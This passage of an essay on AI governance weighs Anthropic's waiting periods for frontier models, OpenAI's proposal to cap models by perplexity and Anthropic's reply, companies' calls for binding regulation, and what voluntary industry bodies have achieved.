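| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

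A six-week delay gains only a few days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect of this delay and called all the estimates for the longer wait highly uncertain.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by only 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results don't independently confirm Lifland's, but they can be compared with Amodei's goal of an extra year or two, which he wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk. Even the 60-day wait would provide about a third of one year.

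METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that rate, even if all of this progress stopped for six weeks of the year, the other 46 weeks would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by the Center for AI Safety in August, supports him. It put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, and six weeks is about a fifth to a third of that lead. Anthropic may therefore have given up something valuable while gaining the public very little time, since its rivals kept working. Investors don't seem to have been worried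 about the cost. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

In September, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice was to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that the lower speed in his comparison should have been 85 km/h.

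OpenAI's record was mixed. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the company would slow down, and later that month he said it would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But on the day he made the second promise, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more capable and independent.

In November OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a common measure, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were picking from 10 equally likely ones, so a lower score means better prediction. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far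 AI may exceed human intelligence and for companies to be required to have safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a company could obey the limit while still racing to build more capable models.

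The exchange was a promising start, because two rivals were discussing a specific limit in public. But no joint safety body produced it or the other measures. Anthropic delayed its training and adopted the waiting period on its own, OpenAI made its proposal on its own, and the White House brokered the accord. The rivals' joint project, the Standards Authority, had not launched.

### The companies asked for binding law

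The best-known reply to the critics is that companies looking for cover wouldn't ask for regulation. In June 2026 Amodei proposed letting the government block models it considers too risky. The New Republic mocked him for offering to save humanity from the products that were making him rich. His November essay went further and called for mandatory testing, external evaluators in every frontier company, and government power to stop dangerous training as well as releases.

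Karpf's objection that Anthropic wants rules that favour Anthropic has some force, because the company already works with embedded evaluators and a law requiring them would burden its rivals more. But the objection doesn't explain two other parts of Amodei's essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he doesn't want compliance with AI law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would ask for the opposite on both points.

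The reply therefore works quite well for Anthropic, and partly for OpenAI, which has called for mandatory national requirements. It is weaker for joint bodies, because the requests came from individual companies and the Forum's members don't all agree with them, as Zuckerberg's opposition to a federal standards body showed. A company also risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass soon. We will learn more if a strict bill gets close to a vote and the companies have to decide whether they still support it.

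### Voluntary work can prepare the ground

Regulators have already turned voluntary practices into law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that under California's law, frontier companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government can check what they say. The report defends this approach on the grounds that lawmakers could lock in bad rules if they act too early and could leave people unprotected if they wait.

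California could take this approach more easily because companies had already written safety frameworks, and the Forum had helped standardise the vocabulary. The White House Accord may also lead to legal requirements, since its text allows for later laws and the administration was considering giving it legal force. Lifland likewise saw some value in Anthropic's 14-day wait as practice for longer ones.

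This is probably the strongest defence of joint bodies, but a law based on the companies' practices can have the same weaknesses. The typical safety framework met only 18% of Stelling and colleagues' criteria in 2025. The Carnegie report says that California should not stop at this law and needs a stronger system for evaluating models. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which is the kind of staff movement that worries Karpf. These moves show how few experts stay outside the industry, though they don't discredit the report.

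### Would there otherwise be no cooperation?

Defenders can also argue that a weak joint body is better than none, and this is convincing for warnings about jailbreaks. Without the Forum, a company could still warn a rival, but they would have no standing agreement on what the rival may do with the information, and lawyers might need months to write one.

The legitimacy criticism is less convincing for other kinds of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models directly, and four companies gave METR access to their internal models without going through a joint body. Critics such as Karpf want government enforcement, not less cooperation, and companies can share warnings under a strict regulator too, as the nuclear industry does. This reasoning would fail if joint bodies made such a regulator less likely, but the state laws suggest they haven't had much of that effect so far.

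The reply is weakest on slowing the race, because no joint body has yet offered a way to do it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said every company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government, not the Forum, to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.
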